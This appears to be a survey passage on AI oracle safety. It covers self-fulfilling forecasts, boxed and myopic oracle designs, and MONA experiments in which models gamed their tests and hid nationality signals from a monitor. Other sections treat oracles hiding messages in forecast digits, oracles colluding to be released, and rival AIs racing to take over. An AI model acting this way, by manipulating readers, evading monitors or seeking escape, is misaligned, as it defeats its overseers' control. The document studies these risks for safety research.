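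The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term performative prediction for cases where a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which may make the forecast false or make it come true. Economists and philosophers argued about this problem from the 1920s to the 1950s, partly over whether anyone could publicly predict social events. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction can exist. Roughly, if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both lie in the same range, a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

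But the graph may cross that line more than once. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money and effort go into the company. A forecast of 10% comes true by discouraging everyone, and one of 90% by encouraging them. A forecast of 80% would also come true, though only precariously. All three are accurate once announced, so requiring accuracy doesn't settle which one the oracle gives, and its choice determines the startup's chance of success. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same worry about AI systems that only make predictions.

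Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The set must contain exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers adopted any part of it and acted on it, including the outcome if the oracle declined to answer. He proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the oracle has no choice about what to report. If answers must be intervals, and announcing a range never provokes a reaction more extreme than the reactions to the values inside it, the interval usually runs from the outcome with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. For the company above, that would be 6 to 10.5.

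This removes the choice but makes the answer less useful. In a version of the startup example where the chance of success is 40% without a forecast, the smallest set covers roughly 10% to 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out the optimistic outcomes. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use. The method also needs an estimate of how people would react to every answer the oracle might have given, although they react only to the one it gave. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

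Rewarding accuracy can favour manipulation even when an oracle doesn't have several self-fulfilling answers to choose from. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is easier to predict, so an oracle that can influence its readers may gain by steering them towards predictable outcomes. In an example he takes from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker chooses between two actions, the first with a 50% chance of a good outcome and the second with a 25% chance. She asks for a forecast for each action, takes the action with the higher forecast chance of a good outcome, and scores that action's forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

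If the oracle is honest, she takes the first action and the oracle's expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it falsely gives the first action only a 20% chance of a good outcome but is honest about the second, she takes the second and the oracle's expected score rises to about −0.56. Her chance of a good outcome is halved, and the false forecast is never tested because she didn't take the first action.

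The counterfactual oracle avoids this incentive because an erased forecast can't affect her decision. But to keep it honest about both actions, she would have to choose between them at random after an erasure, and so sometimes take the one she expected to be worse. This is normal in a trial of two reasonable medical treatments, but it would be unacceptable when the choice is between peace and war. Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors against each other, so that any gain from steering the decision goes equally to the rivals. This worked in a toy environment, though using several oracles can create other problems.

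### Limiting the oracle to a list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, removes the oracle's means of manipulating its readers but not its motive. The developers list answers that they believe cannot lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle has to pick one. In the extreme case, the only answers are "yes" and "no". More generally, the developers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

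People read these answers before the oracle receives its reward. For instance, the oracle might choose from a list of companies on a stock exchange the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Investors act on the answer, and at the end of the week the oracle earns 1 if its choice came first, 0 if it came last, and something in between otherwise. Because no machine has to mark the answer in secret, the reward can depend on human judgement. A foundation choosing which of a hundred research projects to support could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out, even if that assessment is entirely subjective.

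The reward must be episodic, meaning it depends only on the current question. Ten yes/no answers can form any of 1,024 sequences, and a sequence can carry a message even when every word is harmless. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions might give a few wrong answers to complete a sequence that got it released. With an episodic reward, it gains nothing from a release several questions later. For the same reason, the developers should settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question.

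Self-fulfilling predictions become possible again because people read the answer before the oracle's reward is determined. If the oracle names a small company's shares, buyers may push up the price and make the choice correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

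Mathematics suits both designs unusually well, because a theorem is true or false regardless of who reads about it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposes mathematics as a field for developing oracles with limited abilities. Sarma and Hay want to connect computer algebra systems, which calculate answers, with theorem provers, which check every step of a proof against a fixed set of axioms. A counterfactual oracle could write a long proof, and a theorem prover could mark it within minutes, without waiting for events in the world. But Sarma and Hay warn that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in a mathematical tool to mislead people with answers that are hard to verify.

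Outside mathematics, limiting the oracle to a short list of answers protects people but makes it much less useful. Twenty yes/no answers are enough to pick one design out of about a million, but somebody has to write the million designs first. The oracle can only find the best of the options people give it. The list also doesn't protect people from wrong answers. A "yes" won't let the oracle out of the box, but a wrong "yes" to "Is this drug safe?" could do a great deal of harm.

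### A judge inside the box

An argument or a research plan is too long to be chosen from a list of safe answers, and a machine can't easily grade it, so a human judge has to read it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes putting the judge in the box with the AI. The design is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), where "myopic" means that the AI plans only for reward in the current episode.

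The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. There is also a time limit. A new episode starts only when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

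The AI can therefore affect the outside world only after it has collected all the reward it is planning for. It could perhaps persuade the operator to go out and seize a power station, but this would not raise its reward for the episode, so it has no reason to try. The usual argument that power is useful for almost any goal does not apply, because the power would come too late to help the AI earn that reward.

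Cohen and colleagues noticed a gap in this reasoning. The AI has to learn where its reward comes from, and two theories may fit its experience equally well. Its reward could be the number that the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, since the two have always matched. But an AI that believed the second theory would have a reason to care about the outside world, because it could try to trick the operator into starting something there that would later alter the stored number.

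They close the gap by making the AI prefer models of the world that need little memory. Before it has any evidence, the AI gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the working memory the model may use while calculating an episode's rewards. With β at one half, ten extra units of memory reduce a model's weight about a thousandfold. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside. Memory used between episodes doesn't affect the weight, so the AI can still represent the fact that the world changes while the door is open.

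Their theorem concerns what they call benign models, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on any outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. As β approaches zero, the probability that the AI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1. The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that the possibilities the AI considers include the truth about the world and about the human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions during learning. The second is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. The proof also takes for granted that nobody has tampered with the computer. A separate theorem shows that the AI eventually earns at least about as much reward as its mentor would.

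The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, and there is little evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues found that programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. This fits the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but doesn't show that every dangerous model is larger than the true one. They acknowledge that the first assumption makes the design completely impractical to run, because the AI has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

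The theorem also holds only in the limit, and gives no bound on how many episodes must pass before the AI is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early episodes are not too worrying, because the AI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for a system that learns everything inside the room, but much less so for a language model, which would already have been trained on an enormous amount of text about the outside world.

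BoMAI is rewarded for convincing its operator, so its usefulness depends on how well the operator can judge its answers. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as a dangerous failure, since people who discover a bad answer can try again. They suggest using one episode to get a proposal and another to get the best case against it. Their view seems reasonable for a faulty proof, but it is less reassuring for a drug or software that does its damage only after many people have used it. The AI would not be seeking that damage, but it would have no reason to avoid it.

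The AI might also threaten to cause a disaster outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But the AI's answers are useful only if somebody eventually acts on them, and the operator might carry out part of a harmful plan without realising it.

### Would a trained network behave like the model?

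These proofs describe an oracle that chooses its answers to maximise a given reward. A trained neural network may not do this, because a network with a different goal might score equally well.

If training a counterfactual oracle happened to produce a network that valued release for its own sake, a reward of zero for persuading its readers would not deter it. Training would discourage its manipulative answers only in erasure events, and only if those answers were also poor forecasts. When the best forecast is 6, reporting 6.01 adds only 0.0001 to the expected squared error, so a network could hide a message in the last digits of its forecasts with almost no loss of accuracy. Rounding every forecast to a whole number would remove most of the room for such messages. In effect, this combines the counterfactual oracle with a short list of permitted answers, which looks safer than either design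 alone.

Training a network only on past events, which no forecast can change, might not prevent it from learning to steer outcomes. Hudson describes four ways this could happen even if training never directly rewarded it. First, the network may later be used where its forecasts do have effects, and generalise in a way that exploits them. Second, it might have learned to search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Third, selection outside training could have a similar effect, for instance if companies keep whichever model has been most accurate in use. Fourth, developers might build powerful models by some quite different method.

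*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports experiments comparing myopic training with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple settings. The myopic method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, but never for what actually happens later. This is meant to stop a system from learning plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward for a later one.

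In one setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so its measured score was high while its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With myopic training, its measured score was lower but its programs were better. An oracle that shaped later questions to make them easier would be doing much the same as the model with ordinary training.

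In another setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught it. The myopically trained model did about as well as it could without knowing the applicant's nationality. In the third setting, a small grid, a program could block a camera to collect a reward twice. It did so under ordinary planning but not under fully myopic planning.

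These results support the idea that myopic rewards change what real networks learn, not only what an ideal reward-maximiser would do. But the two language-model tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is much weaker than current models. Farquhar and colleagues also say that their method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee that the network has no long-term aims from other sources, such as a character its developers gave it. And the method doesn't help with a single misleading answer. A model that flatters its user gets its reward at once, so a myopic oracle with a human judge would still have a reason to flatter.

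The protection also depends on how the overseer judges future usefulness. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion in the loan task with the result of letting a fixed copy of a model make the decision, the hidden signals came back. Basing approval on real results gives the system a reason to influence those results. The low-bandwidth oracle has this problem because its reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, so it has to rely on the list and a careful choice of questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training never rewards the effects of its answers, though the safety proof assumes that training will not favour dangerous predictors by accident.

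Farquhar and colleagues expect myopic training to make systems somewhat less capable. They give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players thought was a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. A system rewarded for moves that an overseer expects to work would probably never have learned it. Because of this loss of ability, and because they judged the risks from the systems of early 2025 to be limited, they advised against using the method yet. Similarly, an oracle whose reward depends on convincing a human judge has little incentive to give a correct answer that the judge would take for a mistake.

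## Does an oracle stay safe when it must predict other AIs?

If we assume the counterfactual oracle is the only oracle in the world, it has no reason to manipulate its readers, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If other AIs are also answering questions, publishing text or competing for power, the oracle has to predict them too, and they can undo its safeguards from outside its box.

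### When somebody asks a second oracle

Suppose investors lose a forecast to an erasure event and put the same question to a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. Let E₁ be the event that nobody reads the first oracle's answer, and E₂ the event that nobody reads the second's. The first oracle earns a reward only when E₁ happens, so its best answer is 𝔼(*F* | E₁), the expected outcome given that nobody reads its forecast. The investors want 𝔼(*F* | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome given that nobody reads either forecast. These two values differ whenever people would read the second oracle's answer and react to it.

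In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a company would earn 6 if no forecast were published, and publishing a forecast *o* changes its profit to 4.2 + 0.6*o*. Suppose people consult a second oracle only when the first oracle's forecast is erased. The second oracle correctly answers 6, and its answer has a 1% chance of being erased too. In the other 99% of cases, people read the 6 and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is then 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78, when the investors wanted 6.

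That error is small because the second forecast doesn't depend on the first. If competitors ran oracles at the same time, their forecasts would depend on each other. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts a world in which nobody sees its forecast but people do see DeepMind's, and DeepMind's oracle does the reverse. Each oracle has to adjust its forecast to the other's, and they stop only when they reach a forecast that comes true once people read it.

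If we ignore the small chance of a double erasure, each oracle's best answer for the company is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. The forecasts therefore climb from 6 towards 10.5, as they would for an ordinary oracle scored on published forecasts. So both developers could follow the safe design and still get the result it was meant to prevent.

This is milder than deliberate manipulation. Neither oracle gains by choosing a misleading forecast, because its answer can't affect the outcome in the cases where it earns a reward. But some questions have several self-fulfilling answers, as with Heitzig's startup, and the two oracles would settle on one that nobody had chosen. Adding more oracles doesn't help, because each of *n* oracles predicts a world that still contains the other *n* − 1, so hiding one answer changes very little.

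The developers could use a single random draw for all their oracles, so that all the answers to a question go unread together. Separate draws would leave hardly any answers to train on. If each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure, two erasures coincide once in 10,000 questions and three once in a million. But every competitor would have to join a shared draw, and all their customers would have to go without an answer at the same time. One popular oracle outside the arrangement would bring the problem back. Even a developer with no competitors might break the rule. Rubi and Johannes expect operators who lose an answer to ask again in different words.

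Having the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist probably wouldn't solve the problem. People in that world would still want an answer, so they would probably build another oracle, and the first would have to predict what that one told them. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the imagined world must be one where nobody can build an oracle. They don't know how to train for this, because no real question is settled in such a world. The answers would also be less useful. Research from a world without AI might still be valuable, but people there would have no reason to work out how to delay the release of dangerous AI.

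This argument is untested so far. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained one oracle with no competitor, so their experiment doesn't show whether two real networks would drift to 10.5. Simple networks probably would, since each would learn only from the profits it observed. Testing this would take little compute.

### Safe answers that combine into a dangerous one

The low-bandwidth oracle depends on a list of answers that developers believe are harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe developers who are confident that any message of up to five bits (32 possible messages) is safe, but who have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would be on the safe list, but the combined answer could be any of 1,024 ten-bit messages, and nobody has judged whether those are safe. If one of those messages would persuade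 the readers to release both oracles, each oracle could supply half of it.

Whether the oracles have a motive to do so depends on when the developers give the rewards. Suppose the ten bits name one of 1,024 chemical compounds, arranged in 32 families of 32. If chemists can test whether the first oracle chose the right family, the developers can reward it and shut it down before they start the second, so it gains nothing from what the second adds. But if the ten bits are the combination to a lock, five of them won't open it, and the developers can't score either half until they have both. Both oracles would still be waiting for their rewards when people read the full message, and a release would benefit them both.

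The order of the answers matters too. An oracle that sees the first half of a dangerous message only has to complete it. If the two oracles answer at the same time without communicating, each has to guess what the other will do. Half a dangerous message combined with half an honest answer is a wrong answer, so an oracle that expects an honest partner does best to be honest itself. This makes simultaneous answers safer, but two copies of the same model might well expect each other to attempt the same dangerous message.

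A developer can limit the length of its own oracle's answers, but not the total amount its staff read from all companies' oracles. Five-bit answers from three companies' oracles can together form 32,768 different messages. Still, the oracles would need to be waiting for their rewards at the same time, and somebody would have to combine the answers. Two copies of an oracle working on the same question in one laboratory are a more realistic danger than different companies' oracles answering unrelated questions.

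*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that just two counterfactual oracles might collude in a different way. Each would hide the design of a misaligned AI in the least significant part of its answer, and that AI would reward the other oracle. When people read oracle B's answer but not oracle A's, they might build the AI, which would then arrange the highest possible reward for A. On another occasion, A's answer would do the same for B.

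The design that A hides never benefits A, so A would include it only if it took its own choice as a sign of what B, reasoning the same way, would choose. Writers on decision theory call this superrationality. According to the post, whether superrational oracles would make this bargain depends on their incentives and the developers' precautions. The new AI would also have to take control before the scoring, which leaves it little time if the question is about tomorrow. Coarse rounding would leave little room to hide the design. But a comment under the post points out that an oracle need only suspect that others exist, so building just one might not protect a careful developer.

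The post reports no experiment. The closest observed case is the attack on Hugging Face, in which supposedly isolated agents coordinated through shared storage. Those agents could write to one another, which is far easier than guessing the choice of a partner they had never been in contact with.

### Predicting what another AI would write

An oracle may reproduce the work of other AIs even if nobody asks about them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a language model that only predicts text. It estimates how a document would most likely continue from a given opening if that document really existed. A user could treat the model as an oracle by typing the title of a brilliant research paper and letting it write the rest. To do this well, it must work out who would have written such a paper.

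Hubinger and colleagues compare predicting research to predicting chess games. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, the better the research a user asks for, and the later its supposed date, the more likely its author is an AI. That AI might be misaligned and might have written the paper to mislead its readers. A model that predicted such a paper accurately would write it, even if the model had no bad aims and its training had no faults. It wouldn't have to be as capable as the AI it was imitating. They point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing his best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

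How often this happens should depend on what the user asks for. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned superhuman AI already exists in secret, and that such an AI would certainly produce the paper. If human researchers had a 10% chance of producing it, the model should attribute it to the AI about 1% of the time. If they had only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the figure rises to about 99%. A model that is fairly safe for ordinary requests could therefore be very dangerous for ambitious ones.

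Hubinger and colleagues examine several ways to make a human author more likely:

- The user could ask only about the near future, before many more powerful AIs exist. But people are also less likely to make a breakthrough in a few months than in ten years, which pushes the odds back towards an AI.
- The user could add reports of an event that held AI back, such as the destruction of chip factories or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survived. However, the user can supply only reports, and an AI that already existed might have faked them. In the illustration, no report about the future could bring the chance of an AI author below 1 in 1,000.
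- The developers could train the model only on older text and ask about the past, when a secret superhuman AI was less likely. The model would then lack recent knowledge. If they trained it on recent text and described a different past, it might conclude that it was reading fiction.
- They could remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model would learn never to predict any. Their filter would have to catch nearly everything, and a misaligned AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.
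- The user could split the work into many modest requests. If each independently carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, about 700 requests would give an even chance that at least one answer imitated a misaligned AI. Feeding one answer into the next request would be worse, because a year of research that appears overnight looks even less like human work.

They also consider accepting only machine-checkable proofs, so that it wouldn't matter who or what wrote them. They doubt this would help much, because people can't formally verify most of the answers they want, and a valid proof could still influence whoever read it. They accept that careful questions might safely obtain work that some conceivable group of humans could have done, but that a request for anything beyond that practically implies an AI author.

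They also acknowledge a circularity. Predicting the future is safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but then the developers need less help. The method reduces the danger only if the developers can ask about a safer world than the real one.

The counterfactual oracle's random draw has the same problem. A predictor told to assume that people ignored its answer because of a random number might assign a higher probability to an AI having tampered with the number. Other predictors would also still be running in that hypothetical world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the hypothetical world should contain no powerful AIs, which is close to what Rubi and Johannes concluded.

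The direct evidence that Hubinger and colleagues give is one piece of text. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for an article on the future of AI, and the article ended by stating that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, the model named "Sophia". They note that OpenAI had trained this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI. They also got different outputs when they tried again later. The sample shows that a model can attribute its text to an AI, but not that it would imitate a misaligned one. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to chat assistants, because developers train them further with human feedback, and the researchers were unsure whether such a model still works as a predictor.

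### Why a rival might make an AI act sooner

The oracles discussed so far have no plans of their own. But an AI whose training has gone wrong might want power in the long run. With no competitors, it would do best to behave well until it was very likely to succeed in taking power. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that a second AI changes this, because the longer the first one prepares, the more likely the second is to act first.

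For example, suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking control if it acts now and a 30% chance if it waits. With no rival, it should wait. But if there is a 90% chance that a rival acts first and leaves it with nothing, waiting succeeds only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time, so it should act now. Acting now is the better choice whenever the rival's chance of acting first is above about 83%.

A stronger box may not change whether the AI does better by acting now or waiting. If the box cuts the chance of success now from 5% to 1% but leaves the later chance at 30%, waiting is again the better option, and people gain time. If it cuts both chances to a fifth, the AI gets 1% from acting now and 0.6% from waiting, so acting now is still better for it.

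An early takeover attempt is better for people in one way, because it would probably fail and alert them. But Sotala stresses that an AI too weak to take over the world might still be able to kill ten million people or more. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems of modest ability. Each system acts despite poor odds because it expects another to overtake it, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI might instead try only to get enough independence to resist a rival's takeover.

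Sotala is reasoning about incentives and doesn't report that any AI has behaved this way. The argument also applies only to systems with aims beyond the current question. An oracle that cared only about its episodic reward would have no reason to race a rival unless the rival was likely to act before the episode ended.

### An oracle that prefers its operators to a rival

The calculation above assumes that an AI gains nothing if people stay in charge. *Reverse intent alignment may allow for safer oracles* proposes building an oracle that would gain something. The oracle would prefer to rule, but would consider rule by its operators almost as good, and much better than the likely alternatives, such as a takeover by a different AI.

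The proposal measures this with an index, *r*, which is the value the oracle places on its operators' victory, on a scale where its own victory is worth 1 and the average outcome in which neither wins is worth 0. Suppose that honest help would give the operators a 40% chance of winning, that an escape attempt would succeed 5% of the time, and that a failed attempt is worth 0. The oracle then expects 0.4*r* from helping and 0.05 from trying to escape, so it helps if *r* is above 0.125. If *r* is 0.9, helping is worth 0.36, about seven times as much as trying to escape.

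A strong enough rival can still make the oracle prefer escape to helping. If the operators would have only a 5% chance against the rival even with honest help, helping is worth 0.045 to the same oracle, and it would rather try to escape. The proposal acknowledges that the oracle might try to take control if its operators couldn't handle a threat even with its guidance. The oracle might also destroy humanity for a slight gain if it could do so without risk, so it would still need a box that made escape difficult and dangerous.

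An oracle that wanted as much of something as possible would have an index near zero. If it wanted paperclips, for example, the trillions that a human civilisation might make would count for almost nothing beside a universe full of them. The index could even be negative if AIs had more in common with each other than with their operators, which is more likely if many developers use similar designs and training methods. The oracle would then accept risks to itself to make its operators fail, and its advice would be worse than no advice. The proposal suggests giving the oracle goals as opposed as possible to those of other AIs.

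That remedy conflicts with Sotala's argument. The more the AIs' goals differ, the less likely they are to join forces against people, but the more each has to lose if another acts first. A high index would ease this conflict, because helping the operators would then be a good way to stop the rival.

According to the proposal, such an oracle may be easier to build than one that shares human goals, but the proposal includes no method for training the preference or for measuring *r* in a real network. Asking the oracle wouldn't be a reliable test, since an oracle with a negative index would have a strong reason to imitate one with an index near 1.

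## Would developers keep an oracle boxed while rivals release theirs?

Every safeguard described so far, from offline computers to erasure events, works only while the developer chooses to keep it. Nearly all of them make the oracle slower or less useful, so that choice gets harder when rivals sell systems without such limits.

Sotala points out that discussions of confinement usually assume a developer who wants to keep the AI under control. He lists five reasons why a developer might instead release it on purpose, or even put it in charge of a large company:

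- The developer could make more money that way, or might lose out to a competitor otherwise.
- The developer could be a criminal or a terrorist.
- Some developers might think, on ethical or philosophical grounds, that an advanced mind should be free.
- A developer could be confident that the system is safe, either because it seems too weak to do harm or because its values seem good.
- Someone close to death, or a government losing a war, might prefer a small chance of rescue by the AI to near-certain defeat.

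None of these requires the AI to persuade anybody, so training gatekeepers to resist manipulation would not help.

### Speed, and advice that nobody refuses

Competition puts the most pressure on developers to release an oracle where decisions have to be fast. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, so a firm that had a person approve each order would lose to firms that didn't. The American firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software, yet the industry still lets such programs trade enormous sums.

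Armed forces face similar pressure. The US military has sought to move operators from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Some systems that shoot down incoming missiles already leave the operator only seconds to overrule the computer. Remote control also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam and a submarine in hiding can't use.

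An oracle that had to wait for a human reader would be nearly useless in either field. It would lose much less of its value in drug development, where trials take years and a week spent checking the oracle's proposal hardly matters. So the pressure to unbox an oracle depends on what its owner wants it for, and a developer with customers in many fields will face that pressure from the customers who need answers fastest.

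An AI could also end up in control while its box stays shut. Sotala imagines a system that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. In a scenario he calls "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google follows such an adviser on product launches and strategy and grows more powerful. The adviser nudges Google towards increasingly questionable actions, and it writes code that people find hard to understand and that quietly sabotages other AI projects.

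The first steps of that story can happen without a misaligned AI. A doctor who loses a patient after following a program's recommendation can point to the program, but one who overruled it has to defend the decision alone. If enough doctors reason this way, the program's recommendations in effect determine treatment. A long, perfect record is also a sensible reason to trust an adviser, but it shows little about rare bad answers, and the staff who might catch one get less practice every year.

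### Do agents beat tools?

If oracles could do nearly everything that agents do, developers would give up little by keeping them boxed. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for a similar view in 2011. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given their data. A tool then displays the result for a person to consider, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could set nearly any software to work as a tool, and that a very capable tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

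The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence.

The economic reason is that people are slow and want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. Suppose an AI and its human checker each take one second per decision. Removing the checker doubles the speed. If the AI then becomes ten times faster, a decision takes 1.1 seconds with the checker and 0.1 without, so removing the checker makes the process 11 times faster. The owner therefore gains more from removing the checker as the AI improves.

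A human checker may even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings. This is good evidence that a weaker checker can lower the average quality of decisions. It is less relevant to a possibly misaligned oracle, because chess programs don't deliberately suggest disastrous moves, and people check an oracle to catch the rare answer that does great harm.

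The argument about intelligence is that a system learns and reasons better if it can act. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. For example, a clinical trial that assigns more patients to the treatments whose effects are least certain can yield more information from the same number of people than one with a fixed plan. Neural networks also improve when they can select which part of an input to focus on, how long to compute, or which examples to learn from.

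Most of these choices take place inside the computer, though. A developer could let a boxed oracle direct its own attention and pick its own training examples from a stored collection without giving it any way to affect the world. The argument therefore counts much more against a completely passive program than against a boxed oracle. The box does rule out learning from fresh experiments, live websites and other people's software. How much ability an oracle loses that way would have to be measured, and it probably differs between mathematics, where an oracle needs none of these, and biology, where it may need a laboratory.

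Drexler's AI services model is another way to do without a single powerful agent. Many specialised systems each do a bounded task, such as designing a component or testing a design, and together they cover what a general agent could do. Drexler doesn't claim that nobody will build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that people who knew how to build safe general AI could probably build misaligned agents by the same methods, whether or not they had used tools as components. It argues that this danger applies to every approach, so it is a poor reason to give up research on tools.

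Karnofsky's two steps have a similar weakness, because a developer can quickly turn a tool into an agent. The tool might even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could suggest this without deceiving anyone. Karnofsky and Drexler give good reasons to think that advisory and narrow systems could be very valuable, but not that everyone would be content with them.

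### What chat models became

Language models are a fair test of this dispute because developers started with plain chat models, which were close to oracles, and within a few years were selling agents that write and run code for hours. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and designed it to do more complex work in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, says laboratories try to make their AIs act like agents because users want that.

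Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, but developers went on to build agents even though chat models were already popular and profitable.

The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models got most of their early ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, with no freedom to act, which supports Karnofsky and Drexler's view. More recently, reinforcement learning has been one of the techniques behind the rapid gains, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report. That supports Gwern's view, although a developer can also do reinforcement learning inside a box. OpenAI's decision in October to train its most capable models without internet access is an unplanned test of how much boxing holds models back. If those models keep up with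 competitors' models, boxing during training must reduce capability only modestly.

AI systems have also produced some very valuable work as plain text. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it. A boxed oracle could in principle have produced the same proofs, so at least in mathematics, a developer could keep its best system boxed and still publish very valuable results.

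### A model of the race

A developer that fears a disaster may still take fewer precautions if it fears losing to a rival more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this with a simple mathematical model. In that model, keeping an AI boxed would be one of the precautions that slow a team down.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

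Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

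*s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if µ is at least *en*.

For two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team has a reason to change its safety level. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and since a win is worth 0.5 to it, it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, so it also loses 0.005, which cancels the gain. If both teams chose complete safety, each one's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5, but either could then gain by cutting its precautions a little.

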